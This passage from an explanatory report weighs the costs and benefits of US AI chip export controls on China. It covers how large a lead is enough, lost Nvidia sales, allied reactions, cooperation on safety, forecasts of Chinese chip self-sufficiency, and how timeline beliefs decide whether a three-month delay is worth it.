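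Qian argues that no lead will ever feel sufficient, because the fear of losing does not come from the measured lag. When tests show that China is behind, people point to its other strengths, such as engineers, electricity, data, or success at putting AI to use. Qian thinks these matter little to the frontier in the time a slowdown would last. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace missing chips. As for engineers, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

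Qian's account of people's motives is hard to test. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against it, because the company didn't wait for a larger lead, but Amodei's second essay on the subject fits it better. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says the American advantage already leaves room for reasonable precautions, and also asks Congress for three bills to tighten the controls. Unless policymakers decide in advance how large a lead is enough for them to slow down, three more months may not make anyone more cautious.

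### Sales, leverage and allies

The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that sales to China fund the research and talent that keep American companies ahead. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* cites a 2023 industry figure that American chip companies get 30 to 40 per cent of their revenue from Chinese customers. That figure covers all chips, including those for phones and cars, so it greatly overstates the revenue that the AI controls put at risk.

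The loss is also small while other customers want the same chips. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours, so Nvidia can sell most of the chips it can't sell to China to other buyers. The loss will grow if supply catches up with demand. Some Asian data centres have had spare capacity since the November rule on rented compute, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Ahmed. Their owners bear the cost of that spare capacity first, but Nvidia will also lose sales if they order fewer chips.

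Rhodium Group explains that some opponents of tighter controls would rather keep China dependent on American compute and use that dependence as leverage. This works only if China keeps buying and Washington is prepared to cut off the supply. Beijing has largely refused the H200, which suggests that it sees the danger of dependence. Chinese companies did come to depend on rented chips, but Washington has already used much of that leverage by restricting access to them. Washington can still offer licences in exchange for concessions.

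Nvidia may find lost software users harder to win back than lost sales. Ahmed reports that DeepSeek is moving its programs from CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, to Huawei's equivalent. Once developers have done that work, they have less reason to return to Nvidia even if the controls end.

The controls also affect countries that supply or buy the technology. Chatham House says that Washington's reversals make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and that American unpredictability encourages governments to build their own AI systems. These problems come largely from inconsistency, so a strict rule that stayed the same for years might cause less trouble than a lenient one that kept changing.

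Restrictions on models can have the same effect. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times. Foreign customers could reasonably conclude that they needed an alternative, and Chinese open-weight models were available. Losing allied customers could hurt the United States in the long run. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the country can match China's industrial scale only by pooling demand and production with its allies.

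### Cooperation on safety

The controls may also make it harder to agree with Beijing on AI safety. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China, partly because Amodei paired his call with a demand for tighter chip controls. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that interpretation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China takes a more measured view in its podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, arguing that Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

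A mathematical model of a two-country race suggests that controls do little to stop a follower from racing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the work, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Each country's choice depends on the capability gap, the advantage from winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the article, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply doesn't.

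If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more for safety than another restriction. But a follower short of chips may fail to overtake a paused leader even if it wants to, and that may matter more to the leader than the follower's intentions.

The controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. The United States issued the November rule days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

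### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* claims the controls have made China more self-reliant, though it accepts they bought time. The opposing claim is that Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Blablová and Rahman find that Western AI chips were roughly ten times as powerful as Chinese ones in 2018 and three times as powerful by 2025, so China may well have done some of its catching up before the controls began.

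Statements made since 2022 don't help decide between the two claims. RealClearWire (2025) reports that Xi called for a complete domestic AI industry at a party leadership meeting in April 2025, but he might have wanted one even without the controls.

The controls have probably hastened China's switch to domestic chips, though that goal is older than the controls. The better evidence for this is what Chinese companies bought. They generally preferred Nvidia's chips, whatever their government wanted, and the controls took much of that choice away. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors reached a fifth in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to the broker Everbright Securities, cited in Hindustan Times. Customers with few alternatives give Huawei income and help it find faults in its products. Beijing now also protects the market, so lifting the American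 controls might not take many customers away from Huawei.

The controls on chip-making equipment have the opposite effect, because they limit how many chips Huawei and others can make for those customers. Banning finished chips while letting China buy the machines would probably speed up China's self-sufficiency the most.

Forecasts of when Chinese chips will suffice differ partly because they measure different things.

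| Forecast | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum's *Escape Velocity* | China no longer depends on foreign memory chips | 2027–2028 |
| Chris McGuire, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* | The first Chinese chip as good as an H100 | Late 2027 |
| UBS, in Hindustan Times | Chinese companies supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors | 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, weak enforcement | China makes significant numbers of its own advanced chips | Early 2030s |
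| AI Futures Project, strong enforcement | China becomes independent in chips | Late 2030s |
| Chinese planners, according to Astral Codex Ten | China catches up with American chip production | In about ten years |

Only the last three forecasts are about having enough good chips. Matching the H100 would still leave China far behind. McGuire expects Nvidia's late-2027 chip to have 26 times the performance of Huawei's chip from the same year, while Epoch AI estimates 17.5 times.

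Huawei's output this year is probably at most 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in compute. If Huawei tripled its output every year while Nvidia doubled its own, Huawei would need four years to reach 20 per cent. A reasonable guess is therefore that Chinese chips could supply a large share of what Chinese developers want in the early 2030s, if equipment keeps getting through the controls. Chinese chips could be enough sooner for companies that mainly run models for users, because older chips can still do that.

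### How people can agree on the delay and disagree on the policy

A defender and a critic of the controls can agree that the controls delay Chinese models by three months but disagree about whether that delay is worth the cost. The defender expects AI to take over much of AI research within a few years, giving the country that leads at that point a lasting advantage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes planners who think that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) will dominate for a century. If the defender is right, three months could matter more than all the lost sales.

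The critic expects AI's effects to spread over many years, as those of most technologies have. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions whether the race has a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that the United States can gain a decisive advantage unless China is years behind. If they are right, a three-month lead is worth little, while the damage the controls do to American sales and alliances could last.

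Defenders and critics of the controls disagree about whether a short lead could become decisive while the controls still work. Suppose the controls cost one unit of value a year for ten years, and a three-month lead would be worth 100 units if self-improving AI arrived during those years and nothing otherwise. The controls are then worth having if the chance of that arrival is above 10 per cent. A defender who puts the chance at 50 per cent and a critic who puts it at 2 per cent will reach opposite conclusions, even if they agree on every other number.

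Timing matters because the controls lose their effect once China can make enough good chips. The AI Futures Project, which strongly supports enforcing them, concedes that China will be in a strong position if the acceleration doesn't come until the 2030s. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a briefing from the International Center for Law & Economics, also identifies disagreement about timelines as central to the debate.

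Some people hold views that don't fit this division. Someone who doesn't expect self-improving AI may still support the controls because they limit how many copies of a model the Chinese armed forces can run. Others who expect self-improving AI may prefer a deal with Beijing, and the AI Futures Project says it would be happiest if both countries stopped racing. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

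In the numerical example, a better estimate of the delay would probably not change either side's mind. If the controls caused four months of delay instead of three, and each month were worth the same, the break-even chance would fall from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent, which is still between the critic's 2 per cent and the defender's 50 per cent. Evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research could bring the critic's and defender's figures much closer together.
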